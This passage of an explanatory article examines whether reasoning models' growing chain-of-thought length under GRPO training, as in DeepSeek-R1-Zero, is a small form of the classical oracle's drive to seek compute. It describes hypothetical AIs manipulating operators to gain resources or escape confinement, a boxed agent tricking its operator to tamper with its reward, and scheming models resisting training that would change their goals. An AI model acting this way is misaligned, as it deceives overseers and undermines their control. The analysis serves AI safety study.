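# Longer reasoning under verifiable rewards and the oracle's drive for more compute

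## Reasoning length, verifiable rewards and the classical oracle

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Since early 2025, many developers have trained such models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the score of each attempt makes the behavior that produced it more or less likely. When the tasks are questions with checkable answers, the reasoning often grows longer during training, even when the score doesn't depend on length. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

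Older writing on the risks of advanced AI contains a similar-sounding prediction about the oracle, a hypothetical machine that only answers questions. According to this argument, a machine that aims only at correct answers would try to get more computing power, because more computing power makes correct answers more likely. The growth of reasoning in today's models might be a small, bounded form of that drive. It might also be ordinary deliberation within a budget the operator granted, or largely a by-product of the training algorithm.

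### Tokens and computation

A language model writes text in tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of one. For each token, the model passes all the text so far through its layers once and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. The reasoning the model writes before its final answer is its chain of thought.

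A single pass involves roughly the same amount of arithmetic whether the question is easy or hard. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), of which 37 billion are used for each token. A common rule of thumb counts two arithmetic operations per active parameter, or about 74 billion operations per token, and somewhat more once the text is long. A model that answers at once has to find the answer in a handful of passes. If it first writes 10,000 tokens, it gets 10,000 more passes, each of which can use the intermediate results already written. But length measures only the amount of computation used, since a token of idle repetition takes as much as a token that advances the solution.

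An answer with twice as many tokens costs about twice as much, according to the machine-learning writer Raschka. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, published average figures for OpenAI's model o1 at three effort settings: 7,000 tokens for $0.43, 13,000 for $0.79 and 22,000 for $1.31. Each setting works out to about six cents per thousand tokens. *Technical Report on Slow Thinking with LLMs* (2025) notes that developers pay for a longer training run once, whereas longer reasoning adds a cost to every query.

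### Verifiable rewards and the GRPO advantage

A verifiable reward is a training reward that the model earns when a program or an answer key confirms its final answer. An episode is one training attempt, from the question to the scored answer. Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards throughout. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its result in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program compared it with the reference answer. For programming problems, software ran the code against test cases. A separate, equally weighted format reward went to answers that enclosed the reasoning in designated tags, but neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained. The developers avoided using another neural network as judge because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs.

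This basic scheme also has no per-token penalty, so a right answer of 300 tokens earns the same reward as one of 30,000. The only restriction on length is the length cap, the number of tokens after which the software cuts the answer off.

The algorithm that turns these rewards into changes in the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. If the group has G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

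$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

or, in words, the answer's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage sets the direction and the size of the training update.

If 4 answers in a group of 16 are right, the mean reward, ignoring the format reward, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right answers, with all their tokens, more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so a rare success has more influence. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group doesn't push the model in either direction.

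GRPO also limits how far the model can move from its earlier behavior. It clips the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, so that no single answer changes the policy too much. It then adds a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which the developers replaced with the latest version every 400 steps. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, applies the drift penalty to each token as part of the reward. Guo and colleagues point out that this may implicitly penalize long answers and keep them from growing. GRPO puts the penalty in the training objective instead, so the choice of algorithm already had some bearing on how long the answers could become.

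### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

The run began from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained to continue text from web pages and e-books. The developers skipped the usual intermediate stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. However, the base model had already been exposed to reasoning. Its training text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. They think this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

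Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 episodes. The run lasted 10,400 steps and used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. Over that time, single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The gains on MATH, a set of problems in five grades of difficulty, came mostly on the harder problems. Accuracy on the hardest grade rose from about 55% to 90%, while the three easiest grades reached 90 to 95% early and stayed there.

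The average response length on the training questions also rose steadily during training. Guo and colleagues describe the model as generating hundreds to thousands of tokens in which it checks earlier steps and tries other approaches. They also counted words that suggest second thoughts, such as "mistake", "however", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. The word "wait" hardly appeared in early training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

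At step 8,200 of training, the developers raised the length cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Response length and accuracy both jumped at that step, and Guo and colleagues attribute the jump to the new cap. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, explains that an answer that hits the cap is cut off before it states a result and receives no reward, even if its reasoning was valid up to that point. A higher cap lets such answers finish. Some of the jump in accuracy may therefore come from sound reasoning that the old cap had cut short, and some from new reasoning. The training curves alone do not show how much came from each.

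This episode fits poorly with the same paper's statement that the growth in thinking time was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That fairly describes what the developers did for most of the run, but at step 8,200 they raised the cap, and length rose at once. The spikes in "wait" began at about the same time, so the higher cap may have contributed to those too.

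A model's responses can become longer and more accurate over a training run without the longer responses being the more accurate ones at any given point. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a critical re-examination of the method, found that the finished model's incorrect responses were notably longer on average than its correct ones, though incorrect responses also came more often from harder questions.

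### Published lengths since R1-Zero

Other groups soon reproduced the growth on smaller models. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which reports experiments on a range of open base models, DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200 within 80 training iterations, and its performance more than tripled. The paper also warns that longer responses don't always mean deeper reasoning. Mistral-7B-v0.1 often hit the length limit, and unstable training can make a model repeat itself until it reaches that limit, which inflates the average length.

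The largest published run of this type, reported in *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), applied the recipe to Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, a trillion-parameter model. Reward and response length again rose together, but here the researchers deliberately encouraged longer responses. They doubled the response-length cap every 800 steps, from 4,000 tokens up to 64,000, and summed the training signal over all tokens so that longer correct answers weighed more. In their view, GRPO itself already has an implicit bias toward length. The traces then became so long and redundant that training grew unstable. To shorten them, the researchers took the shortest correct answer to each question, trimmed it further, and retrained the base model on the result.

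The final version of Ring-2.5-1T-Zero has three tiers, each with its own reasoning budget (a limit or target for reasoning length, applied in training or use). The table lists its average token counts alongside those of some earlier models. The tests differ from row to row, so the counts show a range but can't be used to rank the models.

| Model | Questions | Length cap in training | Average tokens | Source |
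|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 65,536 (final) | about 11,000 | ARC Prize |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 32,768 | about 6,000 | ARC Prize |
| DAPO | its training questions | 16,000 | about 5,000 | *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* |
| Light-R1 | its training questions | 24,000 | about 9,000 | *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* |
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, low tier | mathematics contests | 4,000 | 2,353 | Tang and colleagues |
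| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, medium tier | mathematics contests | 16,000 | 8,085 | Tang and colleagues |
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, high tier | mathematics contests | 64,000 | 20,817 | Tang and colleagues |

Average lengths are typically in the thousands or low tens of thousands of tokens, well below the cap. DAPO and Light-R1 leveled off at roughly a third of their caps, which would not be expected if models simply tended to fill all the available space. Ring-2.5-1T-Zero is also fairly terse for a recent model. On AIME problems that it, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B all solved, it used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half of what the others used. Some of the extra length may be overthinking, which is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer or that makes the answer worse. Guo and colleagues still saw this in DeepSeek-R1 on simple questions, although the model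 generally wrote less for easy problems than for hard ones.

### Why an oracle would seek computing power

The classical argument predates all of these models. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would have incentives to acquire computing power and other resources, preserve themselves, and keep their goals unchanged. He called these incentives basic AI drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something specifically counteracts them, not cravings or feelings. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will probably pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those are useful for nearly any final goal.

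The standard illustration is a machine with a harmless mathematical task. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, trace it to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture in number theory, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search through proofs more efficiently. In Bostrom's version, the machine turns the matter of the solar system into computing hardware. In both versions, the machine acts without ill will, taking the material because more computation would serve its goal and it has no other goal that counts against doing so.

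Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalize the reasoning in a small mathematical model. An agent acts in a universe divided into separate regions, and its resources determine which actions it can take. It chooses the feasible strategy whose final state has the highest utility. Suppose that nothing in one region affects the agent's utility, and that the region offers what they call a "cheap lunch", a course of action that yields new resources and returns whatever it used up. The agent can add the cheap lunch to any plan that had left the region alone and do at least as well as before, because more resources only widen its choice of later actions. The agent will therefore take those resources whenever its best plan needs them, unless its utility function gives it a specific reason to refrain.

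Benson-Tilsen and Soares present these theorems as easy, and claim that they vindicate Omohundro only to the extent that such simple models apply to reality. Critics mostly dispute the assumptions about the world. Mark Waser had argued that intelligent systems must become ethical, because cooperation and trade are also useful for nearly every goal. Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that a powerful agent would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that their agent does trade, but only while trade yields more than force or other means. For reasoning models, the more important premise is that the agent compares whole strategies by where they lead and picks the best. It is an open question whether a trained language model does anything like this.

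An oracle seems to offer a way around the problem. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes one as a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only by text message. Such an AI cannot dig up the Earth, but it can still talk, and the main risk the paper discusses is that a very capable oracle would persuade its keepers to give it power or let it out.

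The oracle could have reason to persuade its operators to give it more computing power. Let p(c) be the probability that its answer is correct when it uses an amount c of computation, and suppose that its only goal is to make p as high as possible. If p rises with c, then an available action that raises c furthers the goal. For example, the oracle might phrase an answer in a way that leads the operators to allot more machines. For the same reason, it would want more data and would gain from steering people toward easier questions. Below, "classical oracle" means this hypothetical system, which answers questions and plans with the goal of answering correctly.

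A frequent proposal for preventing this is to build a myopic oracle, one that cares only about the present question and so has nothing to gain from influencing later ones. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a similar but cruder measure, resetting the oracle after each run so that it cannot form certain long-term plans. It also describes a test in which the keepers leave extra resources somewhere off limits and watch whether the oracle tries to take them. The test is informative early in development but nearly worthless against a superintelligence, which would recognize the trap. Neither myopia nor resetting removes the oracle's reason to spend more computation on the present question.

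### Selected for, or pursued

R1-Zero has that remaining incentive in common with the classical oracle. Its reward depended on correctness, it faced no penalty for using tokens up to the cap, and on hard problems more tokens may have raised the chance of being right. In-episode compute seeking means using more computation within one episode because that raises the expected reward, whether or not the model wants compute. This is only a small part of what the classical argument predicts, since R1-Zero used only allotted compute, which is computation that the operator had granted for the episode. Acquired compute is computation that a system obtains by its own actions beyond what it was granted. R1-Zero had no way to get any because it could only write text. Guo and colleagues note that even its successor, R1, could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. The developers themselves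 decided to double the length cap.

The remaining difference is where the behavior comes from. The classical oracle uses more computation because it has worked out that doing so serves its goal. Reinforcement learning can produce the same behavior without the model making any such calculation. Suppose a group of 16 answers has 8 long ones and 8 short ones, and 6 of the long ones and 2 of the short ones are right. Half the group is right, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to +4 for the long answers and −4 for the short ones, so the update makes long answers more probable, other things being equal.

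Length is not part of the reward, and the update works even if the model has no concept of computation or training. Thousands of such updates can select for a policy that writes at length and so uses more compute, much as natural selection gives arctic foxes thick fur without any fox aiming to grow it.

A model that learned to reason at length through selection could also pursue compute, meaning that it treats additional computation as a means to something else and chooses its actions by whether they provide it. If a model happened to plan its use of computation, and the planning led to more correct answers, the same training updates would strengthen the planning. Omohundro's word "drive" covers both a learned habit of long answers and a plan to get more computing power, so knowing that a model has a drive in his sense tells us little about whether it pursues compute.

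Reading the chain of thought also doesn't settle whether a model wants more time. When a model writes "wait" before going over a step again, it is producing a word that tended to precede correct answers in training, and the word alone is not evidence of such a desire. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on first-person reasoning that people had edited, and Guo and colleagues caution that the model's vivid style mainly reflects their own engineering. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* had already described the general difficulty, which is that teaching a system safe behavior by reinforcement learning is easier than writing down a goal for it, but makes it much harder to check afterwards what the system has learned to aim at.

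Behavior under changed conditions better distinguishes a habit of writing long answers from a drive for more compute. A policy with only the habit would tend to keep writing at length where length had stopped helping, and it would have no particular reason to use an unfamiliar way to get more computation, such as a command that starts extra machines. A system that pursues compute would shorten its reasoning when extra tokens didn't help, and it would try the command if it expected the machines to help.

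## The view that longer reasoning is the oracle's drive in a small form

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer during training, which can look like a very small-scale case of the old prediction that an oracle would seek more compute. Developers scored the model only on its answers, and it came to use more computation. A drive in Omohundro's sense need not be a desire, so this reading does not require the model to want anything.

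The argument is that the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, apart from a small part for format, and the basic scheme subtracts nothing for each token written. Training therefore favors more tokens wherever they raise accuracy, and only the operator's cap stops the growth.

### Published steps and inferred steps

Authors seldom make the whole argument in print. Its first two steps describe the published design of R1-Zero, and the developers come close to the third in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*. They explain that R1 was free to think at length during training and learned to generate more tokens for checking, correcting and backtracking "to maximize success on challenging reasoning tasks". They don't compare this with a drive for resources or claim that the cap alone holds length down.

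Alec Harris (2026) links reinforcement learning to resource-seeking in *Power-Seeking Agents Will Likely Be Developed*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Harris first considers models trained only to continue text, called simulators, and argues that they have no inclination to gather compute, even though more compute might improve their predictions. During training, each token is graded as a continuation of the text before it, which is treated as fixed, so the model gets no credit for producing a token that makes later predictions easier.

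Reinforcement learning removes that restriction. According to Harris, it rewards each action to the extent that the action raised the expected final reward, so the model learns to consider consequences. He expects the effect to be strong when tasks are long and require general problem-solving, and weak when they are short. He thinks current models are still largely simulators, which protects against power-seeking for now.

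Harris does not discuss reasoning length, so applying his argument to it is an inference. Each token of a chain of thought is an action, and most of these tokens affect the reward only through the final answer. A mathematics question may be a short task by Harris's standards, but a 10,000-token answer is a sequence of 10,000 actions with one reward at the end. GRPO cannot separate the actions that helped from the rest in a single episode. Over many episodes, though, a habit that tends to lead to right answers, such as rechecking a calculation, becomes more likely, and so does the extra computation it requires.

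A second inference connects this to the formal version of the classical argument, in which an agent takes useful resources unless it has a specific reason not to. Tokens below the cap look much like what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a free lunch, a course of action that yields new resources without needing any at the start. A penalty on each token would give the model the reason to refrain that it otherwise lacks.

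The match is imperfect, however, because their theorem is about having resources, which can do no harm if left unused, whereas a token stays in the text once written and can lead to errors in the text that follows. The closest counterpart to their result would be a preference for a higher token limit, whether or not the model used it. A defender of the view can reply that a language model gets another pass through its layers only by writing another token, so it obtains computation and uses it in the same act.

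### A model with a token price

A small calculation shows how much depends on the price. Suppose that the probability of a correct answer after n tokens is

$$p(n) = 0.9\,(1 - e^{-n/8000})$$

Accuracy then starts at zero, climbs quickly and levels off just below 90%. Each further 8,000 tokens closes about 63% of the gap that remains. The curve is invented for illustration and does not come from measurements of any language model. If c is the token price, the expected reward is

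$$R(n) = p(n) - cn$$

The best length is the point at which one more token adds exactly as much accuracy as it costs. Setting the slope of p(n) equal to c gives

$$n^* = 8000 \,\ln\!\left(\frac{0.0001125}{c}\right)$$

where 0.0001125 is the slope at the start of the curve, 0.9 divided by 8,000. At a price of 0.00001, the logarithm is about 2.42 and the best length about 19,400 tokens. The table gives the result for other prices, with the cap set high enough not to matter unless the price is zero.

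| Token price | Best length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | about 900 | 0.10 |
| 0.00001 | about 19,400 | 0.82 |
| 0.000001 | about 37,800 | 0.892 |
| 0, with a cap of 32,768 | 32,768 | 0.885 |
| 0, with a cap of 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.900 |

With no penalty on tokens, accuracy rises more and more slowly with length but never stops rising, so the best length is always the cap. Doubling the cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens adds only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, yet a policy that maximized this reward would use all of the new tokens. Even a penalty per token of one millionth of the reward for a right answer would make it stop at about 37,800 tokens. This is a small case of the classical argument, since the heavy use of computation comes from the missing penalty and not from any special desire for it.

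The result also depends on accuracy always rising with length. If accuracy peaks and then declines, the best length when length isn't penalized is the peak, and a cap above the peak has no effect. Overthinking suggests that some real accuracy curves have a peak.

### Average lengths below the cap

The main objection to the model is that real policies don't use all the tokens their caps allow. DAPO and Light-R1 settled at about a third of their caps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the finished R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens on competition problems from 2024, although the developers allowed it 32,768. It used fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems, more than 18,000 on the hardest, and fewer than 100 on a question such as 1 + 1.

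Part of the answer is that accuracy on an easy question may approach its ceiling after a few hundred tokens. Once all the answers in a GRPO group are right, longer ones gain no advantage over shorter ones. The argument predicts that reasoning will grow longer only where extra tokens still raise accuracy, which fits R1's short answers to easy questions. It doesn't explain why R1 used little more than half of its token allowance on the hardest questions.

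Truncation may explain more of the gap, because an answer cut off at the cap gets no reward. If 12 answers in a group of 16 are right, 2 are wrong and 2 reach the cap, each right answer has an advantage of about +0.58, and each wrong or cut-off answer has an advantage of about −1.73. The update makes the two longest answers less probable even if their reasoning was sound. A cap therefore acts as a penalty on length, even when most answers are much shorter than the cap.

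Researchers who work on shortening answers describe truncation in much the same way. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) treats it as a special case of a length reward, in which a correct answer earns the full reward if it is within the limit and zero if it is longer. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, calls it the simplest length penalty.

To see how large the penalty can be, suppose that a policy can set its average answer length but not the exact length of each answer. Let the lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which most answers are shorter than average and a few are much longer. With the same accuracy curve, no deduction per token and a cap of 32,768 tokens, the expected reward is highest when the average length before cutting is about 14,300 tokens. About a tenth of the answers then hit the cap. If those answers are counted as 32,768 tokens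 each, the average is about 12,900 tokens, or 39% of the cap.

If the operator doubles the cap, the best average length after cutting rises to about 22,900 tokens, 35% of the new cap. Accuracy rises from about 49% to 62%, far more than the 1.5 points in the simpler calculation, because many answers that used to earn nothing can now finish. A policy that maximized its reward could settle at about a third of the cap and still write longer answers when the cap rose. The agreement with DAPO and Light-R1 is only suggestive, since the curve and the distribution are assumptions and other causes could produce the same ratio.

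In *PAEC* (2026), which proposes a method for training reasoning models, the researchers capped responses at 3,072 tokens because their computing resources were limited. About a tenth of responses hit the cap at the start of training, but that share fell as the policy adapted. The researchers suggest that the cap may have selected against very long responses. This supports the claim that a cap restrains length, but it also shows a policy learning to avoid the limit, so an account in which responses simply grow until they reach the cap is incomplete.

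Raising a length limit removes the penalty for answers between the old limit and the new one. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepScaleR's developers raised its limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 24,000, and that performance improved each time. Skywork-OR1 went through similar stages up to 32,000. R1-Zero's jump at step 8,200 fits the same pattern.

Developers can also remove the penalty without moving the cap, by leaving cut-off answers out of the training update. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) gives as a reason that an unfinished answer may not reflect the quality of its reasoning. The Skywork-OR1 team tried this masking but found that it did not improve scaling in later stages, typically once the limit had reached 32,000 tokens, and trained without it. Perhaps the cap cut off few useful answers by then, in which case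 something other than truncation was limiting what longer answers could add.

Rewarding correct answers may itself shorten reasoning. *An Empirical Study* found that correct responses were shorter on average than incorrect ones, as others had found for R1-Zero. Harder questions probably account for some of the difference, and GRPO compares only answers to the same question, so an average over all questions doesn't show whether a typical update lengthens or shortens responses. But when a question's shorter answers are also better, the same selection that can lengthen reasoning will shorten it.

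An experiment with questions about audio recordings is harder to reconcile with this view. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO made the average response shrink almost to nothing. The researchers conclude that the policy had learned to answer tersely, without a reasoning trace, because that was enough to maximize the outcome reward. They report that their own method held length steady and gave better accuracy. So rewarding correct answers without penalizing length does not guarantee longer responses, even where some reasoning seems to help. Much depends on whether the policy already writes long answers that succeed more often than its short ones, because training can only strengthen what the policy sometimes does.

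When the same researchers removed the length penalty from their own method, responses grew without limit and training became unstable. This also gives the view little support, because the longer responses brought no matching gain in correctness. *An Empirical Study* similarly found that models exploited rewards designed to encourage length. In both cases, responses grew because the scheme rewarded length itself, whereas the oracle argument needs them to grow because more computation helps get answers right.

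Small models can also fail to turn length into accuracy. Before R1-Zero, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. As their responses grew longer, these models tended to repeat themselves and made no meaningful progress on AIME problems. A rising p(n) curve described these models poorly, so the main condition for the third step of the argument did not hold for them.

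### Caps that developers raise

The argument is stronger if the cap on reasoning tokens isn't fixed. Developers test a model with a higher cap, see that it scores better and raise the cap. They then need more hardware, both to train the model and to serve its longer answers to users. If the next model also does better with more tokens, they have reason to raise the cap again. The computing power devoted to reasoning grows without any model having to plan for it.

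Some parts of this loop are documented. Several teams, including DeepSeek's, raised their caps during training. The PAEC researchers acknowledge that models relying on longer reasoning might benefit from a larger budget than the team could provide. *DeepSeek-R1* describes computation at the time of use as increasingly critical, because the supply of human-written text may limit further gains from ordinary training. It also names sufficient computing resources for reinforcement learning as one of the keys to better reasoning. None of these researchers describes the process as a drive, so calling it one is again an inference.

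A reasoning model can lead its operators to allot it more machines simply by answering better when it reasons for longer, whereas the classical oracle would manipulate them into doing so. If the important part of the old prediction is where the computing power ends up, selection by developers can take the place of the oracle's plan. Wheat similarly came to cover much of the world's farmland because people planted it for food.

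Competition could make the loop difficult to stop. Harris argues that if the leading laboratory declines to train its AI for long tasks, another may train for them, improve its AI faster and take the lead. His argument concerns the kind of task, not token caps, but a developer that kept its models' reasoning short would face a similar problem if its rivals' models scored better by reasoning longer.

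The natural reply is that this is ordinary investment, decided by people. Developers buy computing power for reasoning because they expect the better answers to be worth the expense, as a company might buy a faster printing press. Such a purchase doesn't show that the press itself seeks resources. The people who raise a cap know what they are paying for, and they can lower the cap again. The Ring-2.5-1T-Zero team shortened its model's traces, and NVIDIA published DLER, a recipe for getting more accuracy out of fewer tokens.

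The token-price model supports this reply, because the operator pays for tokens even when using them doesn't lower the policy's reward. ARC Prize's figures for o1 were about six cents per thousand tokens. At that rate, a price of 0.00001 per token in the model corresponds to an operator who values a right answer at $6. That operator would choose about 19,400 tokens per question and pay $1.16. If computing became ten times cheaper, the best length would rise to about 37,800 tokens and the cost would fall to about 23 cents. The operator would use nearly twice as many tokens, but would still stop when another token cost more than it was worth to them.

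The classical argument was meant to warn of a system that misleads its operators, or acts around them, to get resources they would not have chosen to give it. Developers who raise a cap after seeing better scores have not been misled in this way, even if competition leaves them less free than they would like. Harris himself treats the outcome as a matter of choice. He suggests that a leading laboratory could give up some of its lead to build less goal-directed systems, and that governments could help it gain the time to do so.

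In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophic power-seeking needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defenses establishes one strong enough. A rising accuracy curve supports only a weak version, in which more computation is useful for answering correctly. Neither longer reasoning below a cap nor a developer's decision to raise the cap is evidence that a system would override its operators to get that computation.

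## The view that longer reasoning is ordinary deliberation within a granted budget

On this view, a model that writes a long answer is thinking a question through in the time its operator gave it, as a student may use all three hours of an exam. Training may well favor longer answers because they are more often right, but that alone doesn't make the model a small version of the classical oracle.

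R1-Zero's training fits this description. Writing another token changed only the text of the current answer. The developers had agreed to this use of compute, since they chose the token cap and supplied the chips. A long answer also didn't give the model more tokens for the next question, which came with a new budget regardless of how many tokens the last answer had used.

The training updates and the developers' conclusions did carry over between episodes, including the decision at step 8,200 to raise the cap. The model's answers affected both. But the model would resemble the classical oracle only if it had written its answers to produce those effects.

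### Three conditions that single-turn answering lacks

The classical argument applies to an agent whose actions change how much compute it has. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, lays out Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model step by step. At step t, the agent sets some resources aside, U_t, and invests the rest in the regions of its universe. Each region r then returns resources N_r, so that the agent's next stock is

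$$R_{t+1} = U_t \cup \bigcup_r N_r$$

A cheap lunch makes this stock grow. For a model answering a closed question, let B_t be the number of tokens it may still write. Then

$$B_{t+1} = B_t - 1$$

whichever token it chooses. No sequence of tokens enlarges the allowance, which weakens the comparison between tokens below the cap and a free lunch. A model with tools may be able to change its allowance, so this condition depends on what the operator connects to the model.

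The argument also requires a plan that extends beyond the current answer, because stored resources are useless without a later step in which to use them. Turner and colleagues, whose 2021 theorems Thorstad also examines, conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources when the discount factor is close to 1. This factor reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. At 0.9999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 90% of its value, compared with about 0.004% at 0.99. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests heavy discounting to keep an oracle from planning too far ahead. GRPO has a sharper cutoff, since it gives every token in an answer the same advantage, regardless of position, and no credit for rewards on later questions.

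Finally, additional resources must keep helping the agent achieve more of its goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with an agent that values having as many bits as possible set to 1. That agent can use more energy to set more bits, whereas a model that answers a question correctly earns the reward only once.

This third difference is a matter of degree, because a little more checking may always make an answer slightly more likely to be right. On the invented curve used above for the token-price model, unlimited tokens beyond the first 65,536 would raise accuracy by less than 0.03 percentage points. Almost any penalty per token would outweigh that gain, but the basic training scheme has none.

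### A myopic agent in a sealed room

The idea that the end of an episode can contain a system's ambitions has a precise version. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe BoMAI, a theoretical agent running on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. At step j of an episode with m steps, it acts to maximize the expected value of

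$$\sum_{k=j}^{m-1} r_k$$

which is the sum of the rewards still to come in that episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the remaining steps pay nothing. BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only after all the rewards it cares about are fixed. Outside computers are of no use to it, even if it knows how to get them.

Cohen and colleagues note that BoMAI might still seek power inside the box. By the same reasoning, BoMAI, like any myopic oracle, would have a motive to use a spare processor in the room if that raised its reward before the episode ended.

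The boundary also works only if the agent has the right beliefs about it. BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it might come to believe that its real reward is whatever number is in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits past experience as well as the correct one does.

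To deal with this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favor models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens within an episode. They assume that an accurate model with the dangerous belief would need extra memory, because it must keep track of the outside world as well as the room. Under that assumption, they prove that a severe enough penalty on memory will probably make the agent settle on harmless models in the long run. Their evidence for the assumption is only suggestive. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. BoMAI would also have to simulate the entire world, so nobody could run it.

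The proof doesn't apply to R1-Zero. BoMAI maximizes its reward for the episode because its designers specified that as its objective. R1-Zero's developers used rewards to adjust a network, which could have learned any aim that produced high rewards, or no single aim.

### Goals within and beyond the episode

Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever natural unit the developers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which training directly pushes the model to care about consequences. If a training run lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because no update can reflect anything that happens after the run ends.

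An agent's learned behavior can differ from what its training setup favors. In an experiment by Krueger and colleagues that Carlsmith describes, an agent can take 1 unit of reward each day or give 10 units to the next day's agent. If training pushes the agent to care only about the current day, it should take the 1 unit. Simple policy-gradient algorithms, which make rewarded actions more probable, learned to do that. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, sometimes learned to give the 10 units to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time, even though it was set to ignore rewards on later days.

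GRPO is a policy-gradient algorithm, and R1-Zero's answer to one question didn't change the reward available on the next, so the incentivized episode was probably a single question. Developers also select among models by comparing them and keeping the best, which can favor effects that reach across episodes. Carlsmith expects this pressure to be generally weak compared with the pressure from training updates.

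Even so, a model trained on short episodes can learn a goal that extends beyond them. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. It may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and that goal need not expire after five minutes. Training would discourage the model from spending the time on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, because doing so would lose reward. But if the model simply solved the problem, the broader goal would not reduce its reward, so training would not select against that goal.

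Carlsmith thinks the kind of limits models encounter makes long-term goals somewhat more likely. Training may teach a model to finish within a certain number of tokens or steps, but that doesn't teach it to be indifferent to what happens after a certain date. Developers can offer the model less reward now in exchange for more of what it wants later, and train it not to accept. This may work while the model doesn't know it is in training. Once it knows, a model with long-term goals might turn down the trade to keep training from changing those goals.

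### Resource rationality

The deliberation view also needs an account of when a reasoner should stop. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) draws on a tradition that began with the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in 1955 that people with limited time and memory settle for an option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths later developed the idea into resource rationality, in which a good reasoner maximizes the expected value of the result minus a penalty for the thinking used to reach it. Such a reasoner stops when the penalty for the next step would exceed the value it adds, as in the token-price model.

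Hu and colleagues tested whether language models behave this way without a reward for saving computation. Each puzzle gave a model the values of several on/off variables over a number of trials, the output of each trial, and the logical rule that produced the outputs. The model had to find the two variables the rule used. It could check one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate every pair that didn't fit. Elimination requires keeping track of many pairs at once.

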